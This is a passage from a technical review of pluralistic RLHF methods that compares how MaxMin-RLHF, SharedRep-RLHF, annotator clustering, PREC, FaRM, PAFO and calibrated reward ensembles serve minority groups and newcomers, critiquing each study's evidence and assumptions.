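*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) reran the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF's results for the minority got worse as the minority shrank, and the two groups came near parity only when the minority share was roughly 20%. The max-min rule gives a tiny group full weight in policy training, but that group's reward model is trained on very little data. In the paper's analysis, the error bound for a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of labels from that group. A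 group that supplies 100 of 10,000 labels therefore has an error bound about ten times as large as if it had supplied all 10,000.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, gives the groups a common set of features:

θ_u = B w_u

Here θ_u holds group u's reward parameters, B is a matrix learned from all groups' comparisons, and w_u is group u's short list of non-negative weights, which sum to one. A minority group's few labels are then needed only to estimate its weights. The policy step is still max-min, with an added penalty for uncertainty in the rewards.

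The researchers compared the methods on two tasks with simulated preferences. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority weighted positivity at 70% and brevity at 30%. For school mathematics problems, the majority weighted brevity at 80% and correctness at 20%, while the minority weighted asking guiding questions at 80% and correctness at 20%. The table gives the minority's average score. Policies trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

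| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helps most when the minority is small. On mathematics, separate reward models do better once the minority reaches 15%. A group with enough data of its own may do better without the constraint of a shared representation. The mathematics results also don't fit the theory closely, since MaxMin-RLHF did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% one. In both tasks the two groups' preferences partly overlapped, which favours a method built on shared traits.

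Mukherjee and colleagues assume that group membership is known. Their error bound for SharedRep-RLHF depends on the total number of labels, not the number from each group. The bound can't hold for a group that supplied no labels, because nothing in the data would determine that group's weights. Because the features are shared, a new group may need to provide fewer comparisons, but it still has to provide some.

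The max-min rule also requires more data, because the algorithm must identify which group is worst off. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the number of extra comparisons grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between the worst-off group and the next worst-off group, measured by how spread out each group's ideal answers are. Halving the gap multiplies the number of extra comparisons by about 16.

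### Choosing the number of groups

The number of groups was known in the original experiments because the developers had created exactly two. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) tested the clustering loop on a population without such clean divisions. It used 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and GPT-4o-mini predicted each persona's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. The training data contained 4,000 simulated annotators drawn from these personas, with five comparisons each.

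With two groups, the estimate of the population's average reward was better than a single pooled model's, but with three or five groups it was worse than with two. Aouad and colleagues suggest that splitting the annotators left each reward model with too little data, or that the loop got stuck in a poor solution.

Five comparisons are also very few for assigning a person to a group. On average, two of these personas differed by only about 10 percentage points in their chance of choosing a given answer. Suppose two groups differ by that much on every pair, with one choosing answer A 55% of the time and the other 45%. Even with perfect reward models, five comparisons would put a person in the wrong group 41% of the time, and fifty would misplace about a quarter of people. The simulated groups in the original experiments were much easier to tell apart.

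The sign estimator, which doesn't use groups, performed best in this test. It trains a pooled reward model to get as many comparisons right as possible, without trying to match the percentage of people who prefer each response. Compared with ordinary pooled training, it cut disagreement with the true average preferences from about 12% to 8%. It provably ranks responses by average reward if people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. The Pell Grant example breaks that assumption because a small group has a much stronger preference than the rest. The test measured only the population average, so it doesn't show which method would serve a particular group best.

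Disagreement between annotators also may not come from group differences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether it reflects lasting differences between people or forced choices by people who have no clear preference. Somebody who finds two answers equally good still has to pick one, and a clustering loop will treat the pick as evidence of taste. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes work arguing that binary comparisons alone can fail to separate subpopulations, and that annotators should give richer feedback, such as a ranking of three responses. The survey also covers successors to MaxMin-RLHF that use the same kind of loop but train a policy for each hidden type directly, without separate reward models. These methods still have to infer the types from people's choices.

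### Other ways to share out the reward

Another way to address unfairness is to keep one reward model and constrain its training. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) treats each comparison as a classification problem, in which the reward model is correct if it scores the preferred response higher. It then applies fairness constraints developed for classifiers to groups defined by attributes such as age or education. This can help when a reward model is less accurate for one group than it needs to be. But if two groups always prefer opposite responses, a single model is wrong for one group whenever it is right for the other, so it can be equally accurate for both only by being right half the time for each.

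Other researchers have kept the separate group rewards but combined them differently. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) studies a federated system, in which each group keeps its preference data private. A central server sends out the policy's answers, each group scores them with its own reward model, and the server combines the scores and updates the policy. In the experiments, each group was a country, and the policy had to predict or rank the answers to 2,554 questions from international opinion surveys.

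The federated study compared the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with low past scores. Its minimum rule takes the lowest group score separately for every question, whereas MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over many prompts and then finds the lowest group. Suppose one policy scores 1 and 0 with the first group on two questions, and 0 and 1 with the second group. Another policy scores 0.4 with both groups on both questions. MaxMin-RLHF ranks the first policy higher because each group averages 0.5, but the question-by-question rule ranks the second higher because the first policy scores 0 with one group on each question.

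When Srewa and colleagues trained the policy to rank answers and scored it by how many options it placed correctly, the adaptive rule had the best average score, at 0.61. But plain averaging had the best score for the worst-off country, at 0.47, compared with 0.45 for the adaptive rule and 0.44 for the minimum. The paper's discussion gives the adaptive rule's worst-country score as about 0.61, but that is its average in the results table.

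The same team developed the rule further. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, keep a running score h for each group, made up of 80% of its previous value and 20% of the group's latest average reward. Each group's weight is then proportional to

e^((1 − h) / 0.1)

Two groups with running scores of 0.8 and 0.7 get weights of 27% and 73%. Unlike max-min, this method always gives every group some weight. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, the system switches to a plain average.

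They tested three small language models on the international surveys and on American surveys divided by respondents' traits, such as religion, income and party. The table shows the worst-off group's score on the ranking task. "Fine-tuned" means trained on the most common answer to each question, before any reinforcement learning.

| Surveys and model | Original | Fine-tuned | Minimum | Average | APPA |
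|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International, Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 | 0.329 | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.461 |
| International, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.351 | 0.450 | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.487 |
| International, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 | 0.351 | 0.409 | 0.353 | 0.429 |
| American, Gemma-2-2B | 0.255 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 0.309 | 0.315 |
| American, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.231 | 0.253 | 0.294 | 0.270 | 0.285 |
| American, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.218 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.230 |

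APPA was best for the worst-off country in all three international tests, but it never came first in the American ones. The paper's largest reported gain over averaging, 28%, matches the first row. In that test, averaging left the worst-off country well below the original model, so APPA's gain over the original is only 6%. The minimum rule also left that country slightly worse off than no training. APPA did better at predicting the percentage of people giving each answer, where it usually scored highest both on average and for the worst-off group.

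All of these scores compare the policy with another model's predictions of how each group would answer, and those predictions also supplied the training reward. The researchers held out questions for testing, but not countries or demographic groups. High scores therefore show that the policy learned its rewards for the groups included in training.

A group that joined late could have an outsized effect. APPA starts every group's running score at zero. If a new country joined under that rule while an existing country's score was 0.8, the newcomer's weight would be about 3,000 times as large. If its rewards then averaged 0.7, it would still have about 27 times the existing country's weight after five rounds. The extra weight might be a good way for the newcomer to catch up, or it might undo much of what the policy had learned for the other groups. Srewa and colleagues did not test late joining.

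### People from outside the groups

When a new person belongs to a known group, MaxMin-RLHF can use its trained reward models to sort them from a few choices, without retraining. It did this for the held-out users in the Tulu2-7B experiment, who all came from the two groups in the training data.

The sorting step assigns everyone to an existing group, even someone who fits none of them. Suppose the hospital has found two groups, nurses and doctors, and a chaplain arrives. The algorithm assigns the chaplain to whichever reward model gives the higher product of probabilities for the chaplain's choices, even if both models predict those choices badly. The hospital could check whether either model does better than guessing, which over five comparisons gives a product of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. But a nurse whose choices the nurses' model predicts with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy would score worse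 than guessing 32% of the time, so the hospital would need many more comparisons to reliably identify someone who belongs to neither group.

The max-min guarantee doesn't cover the chaplains either. Suppose one policy gives nurses an average reward of 0.6, doctors 0.5 and chaplains −1.0, while another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. If only nurses and doctors are listed, MaxMin-RLHF chooses the first policy, because the lowest reward among the listed groups is 0.5 under the first and 0.4 under the second. If chaplains were listed too, it would choose the second.

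Including chaplains in the training data wouldn't protect them if the hospital had set the number of groups to two. The loop would assign each chaplain to the nurses or the doctors and pool their labels with that larger group's, which is the problem MaxMin-RLHF was meant to solve. The hospital would need enough comparisons from chaplains to fit a third reward model. It could keep the first two, but it would have to retrain the policy to maximize the minimum reward across all three.

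## Clustering annotators over a shared representation

SharedRep-RLHF helps small minorities by learning common features from everyone's labels. An earlier design also shares its features, but gives each person, or each cluster of similar people, a separate short list of weights. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) works out the theory of this design, including a guarantee for people who join after training. Related methods have since produced tiny gains with real annotators and larger ones with simulated robot users.

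### One representation, many short vectors

A pretrained language model first turns a prompt and response, together called τ, into a list of d numbers, φ(τ). A trainable function ψ, which everyone shares, condenses these to k numbers, where k is much smaller than d. Person i has a vector θ_i of k weights, and that person's reward is

r_i(τ) = θ_i · ψ(φ(τ))

A person's reward for an answer is the sum of the k numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. Suppose k is 2, and ψ measures how brief and how technical an answer is. Answer A scores 0.9 and 0.2, while answer B scores 0.3 and 0.8. A nurse with weights of 2 and 1 gives A a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 1.4, and so prefers A 65% of the time. A doctor with weights of 1 and 3 gives them 1.5 and 2.7, and prefers A 23% of the time. Learned features rarely have such clear meanings, but the reward is calculated the same way.

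Training picks ψ and everyone's vectors together to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If ψ is linear, the model needs about dk + Nk parameters for N people, compared with Nd if each person has a separate weight for every original feature. With 1,000 people, 4,096 features and k set to 16, that is about 82,000 parameters instead of 4.1 million.

Park and colleagues bound how far each person's policy falls short of the best one for that person. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is proportional to

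√( kS / (Nn) + k / n )

n is the number of comparisons per person, and S measures how complicated the reward functions can be. The first term is the error from learning ψ, which everyone's labels help with, so adding people reduces it up to a point. The second term depends only on the person's own labels. Park and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce the error below a multiple of √(k/n). Other people's labels therefore can't fully replace a person's own, and halving this part of the error takes four times as many comparisons from that person.

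### From people to clusters

Training a separate language model for every person is usually impractical, so Park and colleagues also propose sorting people into K clusters. They keep the learned ψ fixed and choose K vectors, θ_(1) to θ_(K), that maximise

Σ over people i of [ max over clusters c of Σ over i's comparisons of log P(i's choice, given θ_(c)) ]

The inner maximum puts each person in the cluster whose vector best explains their choices. MaxMin-RLHF also assigns each person to a single cluster, but here the clusters' reward models differ in only k numbers. Each cluster then gets its own policy. A more practical variant skips the reward models and fits K policies directly to the comparisons, reassigning a few randomly chosen people in each round.

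Using more clusters increases variance because there are more vectors to estimate, but using fewer increases bias because people with different tastes must share a vector. Park and colleagues measure this bias by label discrepancy. For each person, they take every reward function that the representation allows and compare how well it predicts that person's choices with how well it predicts the cluster's pooled choices. The largest difference is the discrepancy. It is zero when each person has their own cluster and generally largest when everyone shares one.

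Park and colleagues' bound on the total shortfall adds a variance term of roughly kK/n to the square of the average discrepancy and takes the fourth root of the sum. Halving that term's contribution to the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons per person, compared with four times for individual vectors. The term also doesn't shrink as more people join, although the main attraction of clustering is pooling labels from similar people. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to the fact that their proof must hold for every possible way of sorting people. The bound depends on K but is too loose to use for choosing it. It also covers only the total shortfall over all training users, so a small group can do much worse than the average.

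### What the theory promises a newcomer

For a person who was not in the training data, Park and colleagues freeze the shared representation ψ, fit only a new vector θ₀ to that person's comparisons, and then train a policy. They state a bound for this person of the same form as the one for training users, but their guarantee for clusters covers only training users.

The guarantees rest on two main assumptions, along with technical conditions on the data and on how uniquely the data determine ψ. The first is realizability, which means that some choice of ψ and θ reproduces each person's true reward. The paper doesn't list realizability among the conditions for the newcomer's bound, and it omits the proof of that bound on the grounds that it matches the one for training users. But the proof for training users relies on realizability, and the newcomer needs it too. If ψ gives two answers the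 same k numbers, no vector can express a preference between them, however many comparisons the newcomer supplies.

The other assumption, diversity, requires the training users' vectors to spread across all k directions, with a spread of at least order N/k in the least covered direction. This spread is the k-th largest squared singular value of the matrix whose columns are the users' vectors. For example, if k is 2 and 100 users have vectors of length 1, with half caring only about brevity and half only about technical detail, the spread is 50 in each direction, which equals N/k. If 99 care only about brevity and one only about detail, the spread in the second direction is 1. The assumption allows for a constant factor, but a direction that matters only to a tiny minority will still be hard to learn.

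Where the assumptions hold, the guarantee also covers people from groups not seen in training, because θ₀ doesn't have to come from the same distribution as the training users' vectors or be a mix of them. In the hospital example, it would cover paramedics whose weights lie between those of nurses and doctors, as well as someone who dislikes brevity even if every nurse and doctor likes it.

It wouldn't cover the chaplains, whose main concern is tone. If neither nurses nor doctors care about tone, nothing in their choices would lead training to keep it in ψ. Counting tone as one of the k directions breaks the diversity assumption, because no training user's vector points that way, while leaving it out breaks realizability for the chaplains. The hospital couldn't discover the problem from its training data, because a ψ without tone can still predict the nurses' and doctors' choices well.

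Other clustering methods are designed for individual users. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) uses fixed datasets from many people to serve one test user, again trading sample noise against bias. Its second algorithm uses the clusters to choose a few extra comparisons to collect from that user. *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* adaptively groups users by their choices between pairs of items, which suits a recommendation service that keeps receiving feedback.

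### Real annotators of Reddit summaries

Park and colleagues tested their design on a dataset that researchers at OpenAI published in 2020, in which workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. The data includes an anonymous ID for each worker, so it shows which choices came from the same person. (Not every method needs this. Halpern and colleagues fit a set of reward functions so that the share preferring each response matches the share of annotators who preferred it. But without identities, nothing in the data links a function to a particular person.)

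Park and colleagues took the five workers with the most training comparisons and sampled 5,373 comparisons from each for training and 1,238 from each for validation. Using GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, they compared a single reward model for all five workers with models that had a personal vector for each worker and models that grouped the workers into two clusters. One setup froze the entire language model and trained only a final layer, while the other froze only the first 70% of the layers. With Llama 3 8B and 70% of the layers frozen, both the personal and the clustered models beat the single one over three runs (p < 0.006). The paper reports the accuracies only in a chart.

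The experiment is only a limited test of the theory. Five people's vectors can span at most five dimensions, whereas Llama 3 8B's internal features have 4,096, so the diversity assumption fails unless the representation is very small. The experiment also included no newcomers. To save computation, it left out the step that protects the policy from errors in the estimated rewards, although the guarantees for individuals require that step.

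In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used more of the same workers. They trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language model, together with a vector for each of 21 workers. They then grouped the workers into two clusters by the similarity of their vectors and trained a reward model for each cluster. They split all 21 workers' comparisons 70–30 into training and test sets.

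| Reward model | Preferred summary identified |
|---|---|
| One model for all 21 workers | 52.1% |
| Cluster 1 | 53.2% |
| Cluster 2 | 52.7% |

These gains amount to about 11 and 6 more correct answers per thousand, and they may not be real. Shashidhar and colleagues report no error bars. If a cluster had 6,000 test comparisons, for example, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, as large as the second cluster's gain. The single model's 52.1% also covers all 21 workers and isn't broken down by cluster, so a gain may only reflect that one cluster's choices are easier to predict. Randomly dividing the workers into two groups would have been a useful control, but the study didn't include one.

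The clusters themselves are doubtful. The paper highlights pairs of workers with similar or opposite vectors, but none of the pairs it highlights for vectors of length 8 reappear at length 16. The reward models are based on the vectors of length 16, for which the strongest similarity the paper mentions between any of the 21 workers is 0.45. If those vectors were random, about 15 of the 210 pairs would be expected to have similarities above 0.45 or below −0.45. The vectors may therefore reflect little of the workers' tastes. The paper's version of Park and colleagues' algorithm also omits the inner maximum. As printed, the algorithm would fit each cluster's reward model to everyone's choices, making the models identical, but the experiment formed its clusters from the workers' vectors instead.

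A small gain in average accuracy can still matter. Suppose two equally large groups agree on 95% of pairs and take opposite sides on the rest. Even the best single model would be wrong for one group on each disputed pair, but perfect separate models would raise average accuracy by only 2.5 points. Accuracy on the disputed pairs would be more informative, but the trial doesn't report it.

On this evidence, the extra models aren't worth having. Two clusters require two reward models, each trained on only part of the data, and two policies to train, test and store. The single model barely beat guessing, so training a better one seems a more obvious use of the same computing power. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary and recommend a proper study that weighs accuracy gains against the computation required. If clusters share a representation, as in Park and colleagues' design, the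 additional reward parameters need almost no extra computation, and the question is whether a second policy is worth training, testing and storing.

The trial also did not include newcomers, although the dataset had some. The dataset's training half has 53 workers and its test half has 63, but only 40 appear in both. Shashidhar and colleagues dropped everyone else, which reduced the test half from 86,100 comparisons to 71,500. The 14,600 dropped comparisons came from 23 people with no training data, so they could have been used to test the method on unseen users. That test would still have covered only new people from the same labelling project, not a new population.

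### A few reward models for many robot users

Robot makers have a practical reason to want more than one policy but not one per customer. In the United States, for example, powered medical exoskeletons require software validation and clinical evaluation, and every additional policy adds to that work. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes PREC, which lets the manufacturer choose the number of policies, K. The 2026 programme of ICML, a machine learning conference, lists the method under the title *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*.

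PREC's users mark short clips of a robot's movement as good or bad. The method has four steps:

1. Train an encoder on everybody's clips, ignoring the labels, to predict how the robot's state changes after each action. Then freeze it.
2. Add K small reward networks on top. Each one scores every moment of a clip, and the average score determines the predicted chance that a user marks the clip as good.
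3. Assign each user to the reward network that best explains their labels, retrain the networks, and repeat. Each network also learns from users outside its cluster, but with a weight of only 0.05.
4. Train one policy for each reward network on the recorded movements.

The small weight in the third step stops a network from overfitting when it has few users. With 30 users, the network for a cluster of two gets a total weight of 2 from those two users and 1.4 from the other 28, so outsiders supply 41% of its training signal. This gives the network more data but also pulls a small minority's reward model back towards the majority. Kim and colleagues prove that the alternating steps never lower the training objective, but the loop can still settle on a poor grouping.

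The PREC experiments used four simulated walking and running robots and 30 scripted users. Each user had different weights on three qualities, such as stable posture and energy efficiency, and marked a clip as good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. Each user supplied 50 labels. The table gives silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are higher when users' true weights are closer to those of their own cluster than to those of the nearest other cluster.

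| Method | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 5 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Fit a model to each user, then cluster | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Same, but given the three true qualities | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

PREC's advantage is small with two clusters and large with five. Fitting each user separately gives noisy estimates, and finer groupings are more sensitive to that noise. PREC avoids this by learning the groups and their rewards together.

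Kim and colleagues then measured how well the resulting policies satisfied the users, using the mean score, the mean among the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which penalises inequality. When the labels were accurate, PREC with three or five clusters beat pooled training, separate models for each user and three other methods on all four robots. The pattern largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. The worst-off users could still do badly. For the four-legged robot, PREC's mean score was 0.468, but the mean among the worst-off 30% was 0.165.

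Removing parts of PREC generally lowered the scores. On the two-legged robot Walker2d, the worst-off users' average fell from 0.481 to 0.364 without the small weight for outsiders, and to 0.188 when the researchers also replaced the shared encoder. For the four-legged robot with both parts removed, the paper gives a geometric mean of 0.421 and an ordinary average of 0.413. A geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary average, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

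A further test on a one-legged hopping robot shows the trade-off between bias and variance. With 10 to 50 labels per user, PREC did much better overall than separate models. With 500 labels per user, the separate models had the highest average score and geometric mean. Pooled training served the worst-off users well when labels were scarce, but did much worse for them as labels per user rose from 100 to 500. Clusters are therefore most useful when people have given too few labels to train their own models.

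All 30 users supplied training labels, and the paper gives no procedure for adding another. The assignment rule in step 3 could be used to place a new user, who would first mark some clips. The manufacturer would then install the policy of the reward network that best predicts those marks, with no further training. Nobody has tested how many clips this would take. The scripted users also all had the same threshold, but real users may differ in strictness. A harsh judge who marks most clips as bad could be clustered with other harsh judges instead of with users who have similar tastes.

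A newcomer who fits none of the clusters would need a new reward network and policy, but perhaps not a new encoder. PREC's encoder learns from the robot's movements rather than from users' preferences, so it may retain qualities that no existing user cares about. In Park and colleagues' design, preferences shape the representation, so it can lose those qualities. PREC might therefore adapt better to a new population, but the experiments can't confirm this because every scripted user cared only about the same three qualities.

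## Reward models trained on demographic groups

Clustering can place people in a group only after they have compared some responses. A demographic label such as age or country is available from the start, so a developer with one reward model per demographic group could serve a new user from one of those groups without collecting any comparisons. This works well only if people who share a label also share most of their preferences. Researchers have found differences between demographic groups, but also a lot of disagreement within each one.

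### How ratings differ between groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, AAAI 2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five dimensions: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so that raters would see some objectionable ones.

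Men rated the answers 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more so than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they most likely describe odds rather than average scores. For example, if 40% of women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean about 35% of men did.

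Members of the same group often disagreed too. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. It was 0.38 among both women and men, so one woman's rating only modestly predicts another's.

Ali and colleagues trained separate chatbots on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and repeated the experiment with seven base models. GPT-4o-mini scored the chatbots' responses. Chatbots trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberal rather than conservative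 ratings, or on white rather than Black participants' ratings, raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 points.

How the developers handled disagreement among raters made a bigger difference. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by about 24 points compared with the untrained chatbots. Training on the majority rating for each answer cut it by 16, and training only on answers where all raters agreed cut it by 4.

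The study shows that a group's ratings affect a chatbot trained on them, but not that the group likes the result. GPT-4o-mini evaluated every chatbot by the same standard, and nobody asked women whether they preferred the chatbot trained on women's ratings.

### Whose preferences reward models match

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang et al., 2025) audited nine public reward models using PRISM, whose participants gave personal details as well as ratings. The paper measured how often each model agreed with each group about which of two responses was better. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The last column counts the models whose agreement differed significantly between groups (p < 0.05).

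| Attribute | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Significant, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 8 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 8 |

Comparing only the highest- and lowest-scoring groups exaggerates the differences when some groups are small. For example, one reward model's 10.1-point gap between religions was not statistically significant. Participants also rated their own conversations, so a group that asked about more contentious subjects could have lower agreement even if its preferences were typical.

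In a second test, language models such as GPT-4o answered controversial questions while posing as members of each group, and a reward model scored the answers. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, compared with −7.08 for Muslim answers and −7.23 for Buddhist ones. These scores are for language models' imitations of each group, which may not resemble what actual members would write.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the answers that 60 groups of Americans gave to 493 survey questions. Elle scored every answer option with each model, converted the scores to percentages and measured how far these were from each group's answers. The models differed widely in how well they matched people overall, but the groups tended to fall in a similar order from best to worst matched, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The best-matched groups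 included Southerners and people with less formal education.

That shared order may not reflect shared opinions. Doubling all of a reward model's scores doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it makes the percentages more uneven. A reward model that scores every option nearly equally will therefore seem to match any group whose answers are evenly spread. Most of Elle's data also dates from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

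Elle also tried to match reward models to particular groups by adding a description such as "I was born as a female" to the prompt. Across three styles of description, the effects were small, and most of the reward models matched the target groups better without a description. If this holds for newer reward models, describing a new group in the prompt won't replace training on its preferences.

Li and colleagues propose a correction called FaRM, which fine-tunes an existing reward model on pairs of imitated answers from different groups that it had scored very differently. For a prompt x with answers a₁ and a₂, training minimises the average of

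(1 − λ)(r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))² + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term reduces the difference between the two scores, and the second keeps the reward model's parameters θ close to their original values θ₀. For a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B, this method reduced the average gap across the nine attributes from 5.5 to 3.1 points. But the model's average score on standard tests of chat, safety and reasoning fell from 90.9 to 82.3, which is a large loss for narrowing a gap of that size.

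FaRM also makes the reward model score the groups' answers more equally, which doesn't help a Muslim user who wants a Muslim perspective. To cover a new group, developers would need to pair answers that represent it with other groups' answers and fine-tune again.

### PAFO, which trains specialists and then merges them

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, try to improve a reward model's accuracy for minorities without lowering it for the majority. Their groups consist of simulated people with common or rare preferences, not demographic groups, but the method would work with any labels. It has three steps:

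1. Train a reward model on everyone's comparisons. Its input includes a learned vector for each user and a few responses that the user liked before.
2. Make a copy for each minority group and fine-tune it on that group's comparisons. The original serves as the majority's specialist.
3. Train a single reward model, the student, to reproduce each specialist's judgments on its own group's comparisons. The student starts as a copy of one of the minority specialists.

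The third step uses the margin m, the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. If m_T is the margin from the specialist for the user's group and m_S is the student's, the loss is

α · (Bradley-Terry loss) + (1 − α) · CE(σ(m_T), σ(m_S))

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two probabilities match. For example, if the specialist's margin is +2.20, the second term pushes the student towards predicting a 90% chance that this user prefers the chosen response. The first term keeps the student's predictions close to the recorded choices.

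Zhao and colleagues tested PAFO on two datasets. In PersonalLLM, 100 simulated users each weighted ten existing reward models differently, and the minority was the 15% whose choices agreed least with the other users' choices. In DSP, 500 simulated users each preferred one of five writing styles, and three of the styles had 5% of the users each. The table shows how often each reward model identified the preferred response, in per cent.

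| Reward model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, with no user information | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| Personalised (step 1) | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Same, with more weight on minorities | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

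Most of the improvement over the pooled model comes from knowing who the user is. PAFO then raises accuracy by nearly 5 points for minorities and slightly for the majority, but it keeps only about a third of the specialists' gains. The PersonalLLM minority had just 15 users with 20 test comparisons each, so PAFO's lead over simple reweighting is only five comparisons out of 300.

When it is used, PAFO needs a person's own vector and past choices, but not their group. The PersonalLLM test used the same 100 users for training and testing. A newcomer would have no trained vector, so PAFO would have to rely on their past choices alone. These may help, since the first past example improved accuracy more than the second, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test newcomers.

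A new group would have no specialist for the student to learn from. The developer would need to collect comparisons from its members, fine-tune another copy and repeat the merging. Identifying who belongs to a minority would also be harder outside a simulation. For PersonalLLM, Zhao and colleagues could calculate how each simulated user would judge every other user's comparisons, but real annotators see only a few pairs.

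### Why a label may not identify a reward function

PAFO and the group-specific chatbots both assume that a group's members have enough in common to learn from one another. Halpern and colleagues argue that such methods treat each group's preferences as stable across contexts, when people's preferences are fluid and depend heavily on context.

The ratings that Ali and colleagues collected support this objection. Gender predicted ratings of toxicity and stereotypical bias, but not helpfulness or emotional awareness. Politics and ethnicity predicted ratings of sensitivity and emotional awareness, but not toxicity. Only age predicted ratings of helpfulness. Dividing people by gender would therefore be useful for modeling their ratings of toxicity, but almost arbitrary for helpfulness.

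People also belong to several groups at once. A conservative Black woman could contribute ratings to three of the chatbots in that study, but the study's design doesn't determine which one she should use. Training a separate chatbot for every combination of traits would avoid this problem but leave very little data to train each one.

Groups can still be useful when their members disagree. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large second group prefer answer A to answer B. A single reward model without group information can satisfy only half of all users, while separate reward models satisfy 60%. The other 40% of each group still gets the answer they like less, and more data from the same groups won't change that. Developers could stop using groups, or keep them without assuming that they are separate and uniform.

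### Matching the split without naming groups

Halpern and colleagues do without groups. They train an ensemble, a small set of reward functions with weights that sum to one, so that it divides in the same proportions as the annotators. If 74% of annotators prefer A to B, the reward functions that score A higher should have a total weight of 0.74. Let p be the true share of annotators who prefer the first response in a pair and p̂ the total weight of the reward functions that favour it. The ensemble's calibration error is

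average of (p̂ − p)²

over prompts and pairs of responses. An ensemble with an error of zero is pairwise calibrated. Each reward function then trains its own policy. The system can show users answers from all the policies, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights.

The ensemble can be small even if the population is large. If we pick k annotators at random and give their true reward functions equal weight, the share of the sample that prefers A in any pair estimates the population's share with an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). So for a population of any size, some set of 25 reward functions has an average squared error of at most 0.01 across pairs.

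Finding such an ensemble is harder because nobody can observe the annotators' true reward functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble from the vote shares, even for a single prompt. Their method therefore builds an approximate ensemble in stages. It fits the first reward model to the vote shares, computes the remaining error on each pair of responses, and fits the next model to those errors. After adding each model, it recalculates every model's weight in the ensemble.

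Eight reward models were trained in this way on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. On new prompts, two to four reward models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single reward function could, since a single function can only predict that everyone will agree.

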